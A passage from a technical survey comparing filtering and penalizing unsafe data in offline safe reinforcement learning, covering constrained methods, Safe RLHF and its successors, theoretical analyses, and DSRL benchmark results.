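This approach needs the unsafe recordings. Suppose that, of the 60 recorded cut-ins from the previous section, the 40 within the threshold cost 4 each and the 20 above it cost 28 each. A critic trained on all of them learns that cutting in costs 12 on average, which is over the limit of 10. If the developer had filtered the log first, the critic would have learned a cost of 4.

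The formula can be wrong when no recorded driver took action $a'$ in situation $s'$. $Q_c(s', a')$ is then an extrapolation, and any error in it carries back into the estimates for earlier steps. Offline methods differ mainly in how they deal with this.

### Staying near the data: BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

The most direct approach is to add a cost critic and a multiplier to an offline method that already keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) built two such combinations as baselines in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *BCQ-Lag* builds on BCQ, which trains a model to generate actions like those in the data and then adjusts these actions slightly to earn more reward. *BEAR-Lag* builds on BEAR, which trains the policy more freely but penalizes the statistical distance between its actions and the recorded ones.

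The combined methods train both critics on the log and then update the policy to maximize $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ while staying near the data. They average $Q_c$ over the recorded situations, using the policy's own actions, and raise $\lambda$ if this average exceeds the limit or lower it if it doesn't.

Xu and colleagues argue that keeping cost low conflicts with staying close to the data when the log mixes safe and unsafe driving, because a policy that closely matches the mixture will also match its unsafe part. BEAR-Lag has one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data. In their experiments, the two multipliers rose alternately, each in response to violations of its own constraint, until reward had little influence. BCQ-Lag did better, but its progress zigzagged for similar reasons.

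Deleting the unsafe recordings would resolve the conflict, but the researchers objected that it would also delete high-reward steps. A policy could in principle combine the fast stretches of a reckless drive with the careful stretches of another drive, but only if both are in the data.

### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning* (CPQ) drops the requirement to stay near the data. It uses three steps to treat unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe.

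1. **Raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.** A separate network first learns to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions. If an action's compressed form is too unusual, the method counts it as outside the data. The cost critic trains on the recorded costs as usual, with an extra term that pushes up $Q_c$ for these actions until it reaches about 1.5 times the limit.
2. **Learn reward only from safe actions.** When the reward critic looks ahead to the next action, it counts that action's future reward only if $Q_c(s', a') \le \kappa$. Otherwise it counts zero. Rewards in this setup are never negative, so zero is the worst possible value.
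3. **Improve the policy under the same test.** The policy maximizes $Q_r(s,a)$ where $Q_c(s,a) \le \kappa$, and again gets zero elsewhere.

Suppose cutting in has an estimated reward of 8 and an estimated cost of 12, while waiting has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3. With a cost limit of 10, cutting in counts as 0 and the policy learns to wait.

The policy update has no multiplier on cost. The researchers tried one, but it worked poorly because the first step deliberately distorts the cost critic, and the inflated values spread to ordinary actions near the edge of the data. A yes-or-no test is less sensitive than a weighted sum to the exact size of an estimate, except near the limit, where a small error can reverse the answer.

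### COptiDICE

*COptiDICE* estimates how often an ideal policy would take each recorded step, then trains a policy to imitate the log using those frequencies as weights. This avoids training the policy against two critics.

Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, and $d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$ the share in the log. Lee and colleagues look for the $d$ that solves

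$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}[r] - \alpha\, D(d, d_{\text{data}}) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \mathbb{E}_{d}[c] \le \hat{c},$$

where $D$ measures distance from the data, $\alpha$ sets how strongly to discourage that distance, and $\hat{c}$ is the limit on average cost per step. A further condition ensures that $d$ is physically possible, since a car can only spend time in situations that it can reach. Expected reward and cost are both linear in $d$, which makes this a convex problem.

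For a given $\lambda$, the solution is a formula for the weight $w = d/d_{\text{data}}$ of each recorded step. With a simple quadratic measure of distance it is

$$w = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 + \frac{e}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad e = r - \lambda c + \gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s),$$

where $\nu(s)$ is a learned value for being in situation $s$. The quantity $e$ measures how much better a step turned out than expected, after the charge for its cost. With $\alpha = 1$, a step with $e = 0.5$ gets a weight of 1.5, and a step with $e = -2$ gets a weight of zero. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the reweighted log is still too costly. Finally, it trains the policy by behaviour cloning, with each step's log-probability multiplied by $w$.

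That last stage closely resembles filtering, since many steps end up with no weight. But the method weights each step separately instead of discarding whole episodes, and the unsafe steps help determine $\lambda$ and $\nu$ before losing their weight.

Lee and colleagues found that policies whose estimated cost met the limit often exceeded it when deployed. They therefore limit a pessimistic estimate instead. The algorithm considers small changes to the relative weights of the recorded samples, finds the one that gives the policy the highest estimated cost, and uses that estimate to adjust $\lambda$. In small, randomly generated problems where the data came from a policy 10% over the limit, the pessimistic version generally met the constraint, while the version without pessimism did not. With very little data, the pessimistic version also lost a good deal of reward.

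### When the cost estimate is wrong

The main weakness of penalizing is error in the estimated cost. Training adjusts the multiplier using this estimate, so the multiplier settles where the estimated cost, rather than the true cost, equals the threshold.

In the earlier driving example, suppose the critic's estimates are only 40% of the true cost. The most aggressive policy has a true cost of 20 but an estimated cost of 8, which is below the limit, so $\lambda$ stays at zero and the policy drives as it would without a penalty. If the estimates are instead twice the true cost, the policy settles at a true cost of 5, with a reward of 17.5 instead of 30. If the critic adds 12 to every estimate, even a perfectly safe policy appears to exceed the limit. $\lambda$ then rises indefinitely, unless the developer has capped it, and pushes the policy to give up almost all reward.

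Underestimating cost is a particular danger because a policy trained to maximize $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ tends to choose actions whose cost the critic has set too low. Ordinary offline learning similarly favours actions whose reward the critic has set too high. A standard protection for reward is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Xu and colleagues do this for reward but not for cost, where using the lower estimate would make unsafe actions look safer.

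The obvious remedy is to overestimate the cost, as both CPQ and COptiDICE do, but overestimating it too much makes the policy overly conservative. Xu and colleagues noticed that CPQ sometimes stayed well below its cost limit because it had misclassified ordinary actions as unfamiliar and inflated their cost. Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic benchmark results of all four methods to the difficulty of estimating cost accurately.

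Later methods still depend on learned costs. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict actions from the course of the episode and adds a penalty based on learned estimates of reward and cost. The paper reports better results than earlier methods across 38 tasks, and the model can adapt to a new threshold without retraining.

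### Safe RLHF

Language-model developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses to the same request, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added an explicit cost to this procedure.

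Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, and an annotator who can give only one verdict has to decide privately how to weigh the two. Annotators also agreed with each other more often when they judged the two separately, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

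The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model $R(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a request $x$. The harmlessness comparisons, together with labels for whether each response was harmful in any of 14 categories, trained a cost model $C(x,y)$. The labels are needed because comparisons show only which of two responses is worse, and a threshold needs an absolute scale. They set the zero point, so that harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below it.

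Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost below zero, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. They set the limit, $\kappa$, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Because harmless responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +5 average −3.1, which satisfies the stricter limit even though one response in ten is harmful.

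The multiplier follows a slightly different rule from the one above:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar{C} - \kappa),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the step size and $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent costs. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. The researchers also divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large multiplier doesn't cause violent updates, and penalize the model for moving far from its starting point.

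The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters, and ran for three rounds. Before the second and third, people attacked the model with new requests, and the successful attacks were added to the training set. On the evaluation requests, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also rated the final model as considerably more helpful. The original model had few safeguards, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The figures also combine the effects of the constraint, the new data and the repeated training.

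A more direct test of the adaptive multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness over safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier on both measures, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The language model writes its own responses during training, so the developer does not have to guess what a new policy would do, unlike in offline driving. But the cost is still an estimate. The cost models in the second and third rounds correctly classified about 85% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

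### Successors to Safe RLHF

Researchers have since tried to improve the cost model, the multiplier and the kind of guarantee. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that the 2023 cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that merely advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith. They also object to training on pairwise comparisons, because the loss pushes one response towards a higher cost even when both are harmless. In addition, six responses yield fifteen comparisons but only six safety labels. Their replacement learns from safe and unsafe labels alone and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, because a plain safety classifier gave them much smaller safety gains than their combined model. The two groups used different data and labelling rules,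 so the better design may depend on the labels available.

Pandit and colleagues also return to a fixed penalty, but one that applies only to the excess:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \bar{R}(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \bar{C}(\pi) - \kappa\big).$$

This formula avoids the main fault of the fixed weights discussed earlier. In the driving example, an ordinary weight of 3 produced a needlessly low cost of 5. Here, any weight above 2 gives a cost of exactly 10, because reducing the cost below 10 brings no benefit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism. The accompanying theorem shows that a large enough $\lambda$ keeps the violation within any chosen amount, but it assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it covers only the average of the estimated costs.

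The multiplier's oscillations also matter because the standard guarantees apply to the average of all the models produced during training, whereas a developer releases the last one, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In a simple example with two quantities, an algorithm that updates both at once, each from the other's old value, spirals away from the solution. Their algorithm predicts the next change in the policy and the multiplier and corrects for it. They prove that the final model then converges to the optimum, or to a point near it when the policy is a neural network.

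They also give a formula for the best possible policy at a fixed $\lambda$, which in the notation used here is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one extra unit of cost makes a response about seven times less likely than an equally helpful alternative. The probability never reaches zero, however large the cost. Penalizing in this form suppresses a harmful response that the original model could produce, but does not remove it.

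Other successors keep the basic design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes variants that replace the average constraint with a high-confidence guarantee or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

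The reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released in 2023 are still used to score responses. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to train a small language model. If a cost model misjudges a certain kind of response, experiments that use it for both training and scoring will not reveal the mistake.

### Penalties without a named cost

Much safety training for language models has no cost function, threshold or multiplier, but still works by penalizing. In ordinary preference training, an annotator marks one response $y_w$ as better than another, $y_l$, and the reward model minimizes

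$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens. If the rejected response is the abusive one, its reward drops relative to the polite one, and reinforcement learning then makes the model less likely to write it. Some newer methods skip the reward model and widen the gap between the two responses' probabilities directly. A blunter alternative is unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each token in an unwanted text.

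All of these methods keep the unsafe example in the data and use an objective that discourages it, but none has a separate penalty for harm. The annotators set the trade-off between helpfulness and safety through their individual choices, and the developer can't change it later without collecting new preferences. When Dai and colleagues trained on single overall preferences, the model became notably more helpful, but its safety improved much less than with separate labels.

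Helpfulness and safety are not always opposed, though. In an experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained only on the helpfulness reward beat its starting point on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. The paper's explanation is that good answers to ordinary requests tend to be harmless too, whereas speed and safety conflict directly in robot control. Adding an explicit cost raised the figure considerably, to 76.5% with Safe RLHF and 82.1% with the paper's own method.

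Refusal training is the least obvious case because it penalizes compliance with harmful requests without needing an example of it. The developer writes harmful requests, pairs each with a polite refusal, and trains the model to predict the refusal. This is behaviour cloning on safe responses, but the probabilities of all possible responses to a request must add up to one. A model that complies 90% of the time can give a refusal a probability of at most 10%, for a loss of at least 2.3, and it can get below 2.3 only by complying less often.

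Here the harmful request serves as the unsafe example, because it marks where the model should behave differently. Filtering, by contrast, would leave the model with no particular response to such a request. If the refusals cover too wide a range of requests, the model can become overcautious, like a driving policy whose critic overestimates cost. What the model learned in pretraining about how to comply can also remain in its weights, so later training may bring the behaviour back.

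## When the two routes give the same policy and when they do not

Filtering and penalizing lead to exactly the same policy when the penalty on unsafe trajectories is unlimited, reward plays no part, and the policy must otherwise stay as close as possible to the recorded behaviour. Chance, gaps in the data and the way neural networks generalize can each make the policies differ.

### One formula for both

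Write $\mu(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ in the data, and let $C(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A penalizing method that stays near the data maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(\tau) - \lambda C(\tau)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are, as before, the weights on cost and on departures from the starting distribution, here the data. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(\pi/\mu)]$, which measures how far $\pi$ is from $\mu$ and is zero only when they are identical. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this objective for language models, with a single reward in place of $R - \lambda C$. As in Li, Ju and Shroff's formula from the previous section, the best possible policy is

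$$\pi^{*}(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(\tau)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(\tau) - \lambda C(\tau)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives $R - \lambda C = \beta \log(\pi^{*}/\mu) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^{*}$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same argument for whole trajectories of language-model agents.

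The penalty multiplies the weight of every unsafe trajectory by $\exp(-\lambda/\beta)$, which approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows, and leaves the weights of safe trajectories unchanged. If there is also no reward term, the safe trajectories keep their original proportions, and the limit is the distribution that filtering is meant to produce. Korbak, Perez and Buckley illustrate this case with a dialogue system that must never curse. They also mention that such a rule can be applied without retraining by discarding any unacceptable output and generating another.

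### A worked example

Suppose that the same actions always have the same result, and that every recorded driver follows one of three trajectories. Trajectory A is safe, has a reward of 4 and makes up 50% of the data. B is safe, has a reward of 6 and makes up 20%. C is unsafe, has a reward of 10 and makes up 30%. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives the following policies.

| Policy | A | B | C (unsafe) | Mean reward |
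|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all the data | 50% | 20% | 30% | 6.20 |
| Clone of the filtered data | 71% | 29% | 0% | 4.57 |
| Reward, no penalty (λ = 0) | 7% | 8% | 85% | 9.27 |
| Reward, λ = 10 | 46% | 50% | 3.7% | 5.23 |
| Reward, unlimited λ | 48% | 52% | 0% | 5.04 |

With an unlimited penalty, the policy is as safe as the filtered clone but gets more reward, because it favours B over A. A developer could get the same policy by deleting C and weighting the remaining examples by $\exp(R/\beta)$, so this advantage doesn't come from the unsafe data.

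At $\lambda = 10$, the policy earns slightly more still, but it takes the unsafe trajectory about once in 27 episodes. An adaptive multiplier would stop at about 9.4 if the developer allowed 5% of episodes to be unsafe. It would grow without limit only if the developer allowed none.

The size of $\beta$ matters too. If $\beta$ is very large, reward has little influence, and a policy with an unlimited penalty approaches the filtered clone. If $\beta$ is close to zero, any $\lambda$ above 4 makes the policy choose B almost every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this *distribution collapse*. This may be fine for a driver, but a language model that always writes its single highest-scoring text is no longer useful for most purposes.

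### Safe by luck

A trajectory includes events that the driver doesn't control, such as whether another car brakes in time. When these events are uncertain, a filter also selects for good luck.

Suppose 100 drivers reach a junction. Fifty wait and 50 cross through a risky gap, where one crossing in ten ends in a crash. Filtering the 5 crashes out of the log leaves 95 recordings, of which 45, or 47%, are crossings. A policy cloned from them crosses 47% of the time, and its crossings are as dangerous as the originals, so it crashes in 4.7% of episodes, compared with 5% without filtering. A larger log would give the same result. Even if the developer could put the clone on the road, record it, filter again and repeat, it would take 44 rounds to bring the share of crossings below 1%.

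*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a gambling task. One action always pays 1 and two others are gambles, one of which loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1. Among recorded episodes that paid exactly 1, two thirds took the reliable action and one third took the losing gamble. A policy cloned from those episodes gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, although the reliable action would have earned 1 every time. The paper proves that a policy trained this way reliably achieves an outcome only if the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. Crash-free episodes fail this condition, because the other car is more likely to have braked in an episode without a crash.

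How much chance is too much? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed a form of filtering that clones only the trajectories with the highest total reward. With a reward between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, the clone's average falls short of the cutoff by at most

$$\epsilon\,\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\Big)\,H^2.$$

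Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a step does not have its usual result, and $\alpha$ measures how well the selected trajectories cover the starting situations. If only the starting situation is random, the shortfall is zero. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound is 1.6 for a 20-step episode, where the highest possible reward is 20, and 40 for a 100-step episode. Like the earlier bounds on compounding errors, this is a worst-case figure.

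*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to safety costs, for policies that take a target cost as an input. In the paper's tests, the actual cost often missed the target. Some policies exceeded it, others were far too cautious, and some did both at different targets. To correct this, the paper proposes adjusting the targets after training through careful trials, which a developer with only logged data can't run.

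A penalty on *expected* cost handles the junction correctly. Suppose crossing earns 10, with or without a crash, and waiting earns 6. If a crash costs 1, crossing has an expected cost of 0.1 and is worth $10 - 0.1\lambda$ on average, so waiting is better when $\lambda$ exceeds 40.

However, a method that applies the formula for $\pi^{*}$ directly to trajectories makes the same mistake as filtering. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that such reweighting is exact in a deterministic world but produces risk-seeking behaviour in an uncertain one. With $\beta = 1$, it values crossing at

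$$\log\big(0.9\,e^{10} + 0.1\,e^{10-\lambda}\big),$$

which never falls below 9.89, however large the penalty for crashing. Waiting is worth only 6, so the policy still prefers to cross. The calculation lets the policy choose the road's response along with its own action, and assumes that the road will cooperate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of the method.

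The correction is to hold the environment's behaviour fixed and optimize only the policy. This weights each action by its expected reward and expected cost. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) also derives this correction. With $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 80$, the corrected policy crosses 12% of the time and crashes in 1.2% of episodes, and both rates approach zero as $\lambda$ grows.

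A language model avoids the problem when it writes a document on its own, but luck affects outcomes again when the model acts as an agent and deals with websites, tools or users.

Filtering can also avoid selecting for luck if the developer labels decisions instead of outcomes. If the label "unsafe" applies to crossing the gap, whether or not a crash follows, the filter removes all 50 crossings. Paster and colleagues automated a version of this idea. Their method groups trajectories so that the grouping reveals as little as possible about chance events in the environment, then labels each trajectory with its group's average reward. In the gambling task, this method earned the full 1.0, whereas a policy conditioned on the actual reward earned about zero. It also did better than reward conditioning on the board game Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048, where it beat a strong value-based method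 as well.

*ClawTrack* (2026) applies a similar principle to language-model agents by grading how an agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. It fine-tuned models on 5,000 of about 20,000 recorded attempts, chosen either for the best process scores or at random from those that had reached the right outcome. Selecting by process improved results by 10 to 19 points, depending on the model's size, when each model had three attempts per task. The attempts with the best process scores probably differ in other ways besides including fewer lucky successes, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of luck alone.

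Penalizing needs enough data to tell a safe action from a lucky one. A log of only ten crossings has a 35% chance of containing no crashes, and a cost critic trained on such a log would have no evidence of danger. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same weakness in reinforcement learning for language-model agents. An action tried only once can get a large positive score because the agent happened to succeed afterwards. This becomes more common as training proceeds, since a more capable agent often recovers from its poor choices.

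### Combining parts of different trajectories

Suppose two drivers take the same route through a junction. One incurs a cost of 12 before the junction and none after it, and the other does the reverse. Filtering out drives with a total cost above 10 discards both and leaves nothing to imitate, even though the cost-free parts of the two drives together cover the whole route.

A cost critic can find that combination. It learns from the first drive that there is a way to continue from the junction at no cost. It can then use that lower estimate when it evaluates the second driver's approach to the junction. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this passing back of values is why value-based methods can do *trajectory stitching*, which means combining good parts of different recordings into something better than any of them.

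Limited data makes the difference much larger on long tasks. Suppose a road has ten sections and drivers handle each one cleanly half the time, independently of the others. Only one drive in 1,024 is clean throughout, so a log of 100 drives has about a 9% chance of containing even one. But the log will have around 50 clean examples of each section, which is plenty for a method that can combine them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task in which a method that selects by total reward needs exponentially more data as episodes get longer.

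More data doesn't always help. In another of their examples, one group of episodes starts at the place of interest, reaches a certain point and then always fails. A second group starts elsewhere, reaches the same point and always succeeds. However many episodes the developer collects, none goes from the first starting place to success. Value-based learning finds that path, but a policy that imitates episodes according to their total reward doesn't.

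Cloning can accidentally combine parts of safe trajectories into an unsafe one. For example, two drives might both pass a filter with a cost threshold of 10, one with a cost of 8 in the first half and none in the second, and the other with the reverse. A cloned policy that sees only the current situation may follow either driver in each half. If it picks each with equal probability, a quarter of its episodes will have a total cost of 16, even though the average is still 8.

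Value-based methods don't stitch reliably either. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with two small navigation datasets. A simple network conditioned on total reward did almost as well as the value-based methods on the easier dataset. The harder one added recordings that led away from the goal, and there the network failed and one of the value-based methods also did poorly.

Having several safety limits makes the problem worse for both routes. If there are three independent limits and half the drives meet each one, only an eighth of the drives pass a filter that requires all three. Penalizing keeps the data, but *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) points out that penalties for different limits can pull a shared network in conflicting directions.

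Developers can also do the stitching before training. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) looks for places where a robot could move from one recording to a better part of another. It generates the connecting movement and uses a learned model to check that the robot's actions would reach the target. This can save useful behaviour from failed episodes, and it produces action sequences that a policy can imitate. So although penalizing has an advantage over plain filtering, it doesn't have that advantage over every imitation method.

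### What a network learns from examples it should not copy

The formula for $\pi^{*}$ treats each trajectory as a separate entry in a table, so deleting one changes only the proportions of the rest. But a neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so deleting an unsafe drive can also remove what the network would have learned from it about road layouts and other cars that appear in safe drives.

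This argument appears in several fields. Korbak and colleagues argue in their 2023 study of pretraining that offensive text should stay in the training data because a less diverse dataset can make a model less robust. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make a similar argument about control, that conditioning on reward lets a policy learn from every trajectory, whereas filtering uses only those that pass. They expect conditioning to help when poor trajectories still contain useful information, though the network must also learn a harder function. A later section covers the evidence on whether such features help a model recognize harm.

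*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes a compromise used to train models to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Keeping only top-tier games gave better examples but fewer of them, and the model generalized worse. The researchers therefore trained the model to imitate all the games first, then continued training on the top-tier ones at a lower learning rate. This model generalized better than one trained on either set alone. However, the lower-tier games were weak rather than dangerous. If they had been unsafe, the model would have learned to imitate unsafe behaviour in the first stage and had to unlearn it in the second.

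Two methods with the same ideal policy can also behave differently during training. Filtering maximizes $\log \pi(\tau)$ over safe trajectories, and this value can never exceed zero. A simple penalty subtracts $\log \pi(\tau)$ for an unsafe trajectory, which increases the objective without limit as $\pi(\tau)$ approaches zero. Training can therefore keep making the trajectory less likely even when its probability is already tiny, and these updates can damage the rest of the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as catastrophic failure and notes that dropping the negative examples prevents it.

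That stability has a price. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarizes a result by Qin and Springenberg, who showed that fine-tuning on selected examples optimizes only a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. For filtering, the bound follows from the inequality $x \ge 1 + \log x$, with $x = \pi/\mu$:

$$P_{\pi}(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; \sum_{\tau\ \text{safe}} \mu(\tau)\Big(1 + \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\Big).$$

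The right-hand side is the filtering objective plus a constant, so raising the objective raises a guaranteed minimum for the chance of safe behaviour. The guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the data. In the three-trajectory example, the filtered clone is certain to be safe, but the bound gives only 95%. A policy that always chooses A is just as safe, but the bound is minus infinity because that policy never chooses B.

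The two routes also differ when the policy is too simple to match the target exactly. Suppose recorded drivers pass a fallen branch 1.5 metres to the left or right, in equal numbers, and the developer has filtered out everyone who hit it. If the policy can express only a single bell curve over steering positions, the best clone is centred halfway between the two groups, on the branch. Penalizing pushes the policy towards one side, because the penalty depends on what the policy itself would do. Korbak, Perez and Buckley make the general point in terms of divergence, with supervised training averaging the mismatch over the data and reinforcement learning averaging it over the policy's own behaviour.

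### Offline reinforcement learning against cloning in theory

The most direct theoretical comparison is by Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. They studied tasks whose total reward is at most 1, such as those that a robot either completes or fails. They compared cloning with a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning that deliberately underestimates the value of actions with little data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

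$$\underbrace{\frac{(K-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}}_{\text{cloning}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{KSH}{N}} + \frac{KSH}{N}}_{\text{offline reinforcement learning}},$$

where $S$ is the number of possible situations, $N$ the number of recorded steps and $H$ the effective length of the task. $K$ measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour. It is 1 for data from the best policy itself, and 2 if some of that policy's steps are half as common in the data as they should be.

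With perfect demonstrations, $K = 1$ and cloning is about as good as any offline method can be without further assumptions. With mixed data, collecting more of it does not remove the first term for cloning, but it shrinks both terms for offline reinforcement learning towards zero. Filtering can bring $K$ closer to 1, but it also reduces $N$.

The gap is larger if the recordings are noisy but include enough of the situations that the best policy would visit. The upper bound on the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning can then grow only with $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for cloning, filtered or not, grows with $H$, so making a task four times as long doubles the first bound and quadruples the second. This supports keeping imperfect examples, including ones that show what happens after a mistake.

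Offline reinforcement learning can also beat cloning on near-perfect data if only a few moments in the task are critical. A robot can approach an object in many ways but has to grasp it precisely, and reward helps it learn which details don't matter. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with walking along a cliff edge, where one wrong step anywhere is fatal. Driving in dangerous situations may be more like the cliff walk, so this advantage could be smallest where safety matters most. The theorems also cover only reward, with no limit on cost.

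Their experiments support the case for noisy data. On three simulated grasping tasks, cloning expert demonstrations succeeded between 15% and 33% of the time. Offline reinforcement learning on the same amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts, succeeded between 86% and 92% of the time. But offline reinforcement learning needed careful tuning. On one of those tasks, with expert data only, it succeeded 23% of the time without tuning and 52% with tuning, compared with 33% for cloning.

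## Benchmark results in robot control and driving simulators

DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), released by Liu and colleagues in 2023, is the standard benchmark for offline learning under a cost limit. In their results, filtering usually stays within the limit but earns little reward, while the penalizing methods exceed the limit on some tasks and are overly conservative on others. Later methods have recovered much of the missing reward. One of the most successful trains only on safe trajectories, which suggests that deleting unsafe data was not the main reason filtering earned little reward.

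### How DSRL works

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators. In some of the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. In the others, they move in circles inside a boundary or run under a speed limit. In the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run or circle inside boundaries. The other nine are MetaDrive driving tasks, each combining easy, medium or hard roads with sparse, medium or dense traffic.

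To produce the robot data, the researchers trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the permitted cost, and recorded trajectories during training. They then thinned out trajectories with nearly the same total reward and cost. For MetaDrive, they used a rule-based driver and varied its aggressiveness. This produced more than 75,000 trajectories, ranging from cautious to reckless. A cloned policy reproduces the proportions of behaviour in its data, so the score of BC-All, which imitates all the trajectories, partly reflects the mixture the researchers chose.

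Reward is scaled so that the lowest total recorded for a task is 0 and the highest is 1, but a policy can score outside that range. Cost is divided by the threshold $\kappa$, so the limit is always 1. The thresholds are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Each published figure is the average of 180 test episodes, 20 for each combination of the three thresholds and three random seeds.

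Averaging over thresholds can hide violations. A driving policy that always incurs a cost of 15 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at the three thresholds. Its average is 0.875, which counts as safe even though the policy exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

### The original results

The table shows the averages over all 38 tasks, with reward first and cost second in each cell. The last column counts the tasks on which a method's average cost was within the limit.

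| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |
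| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |

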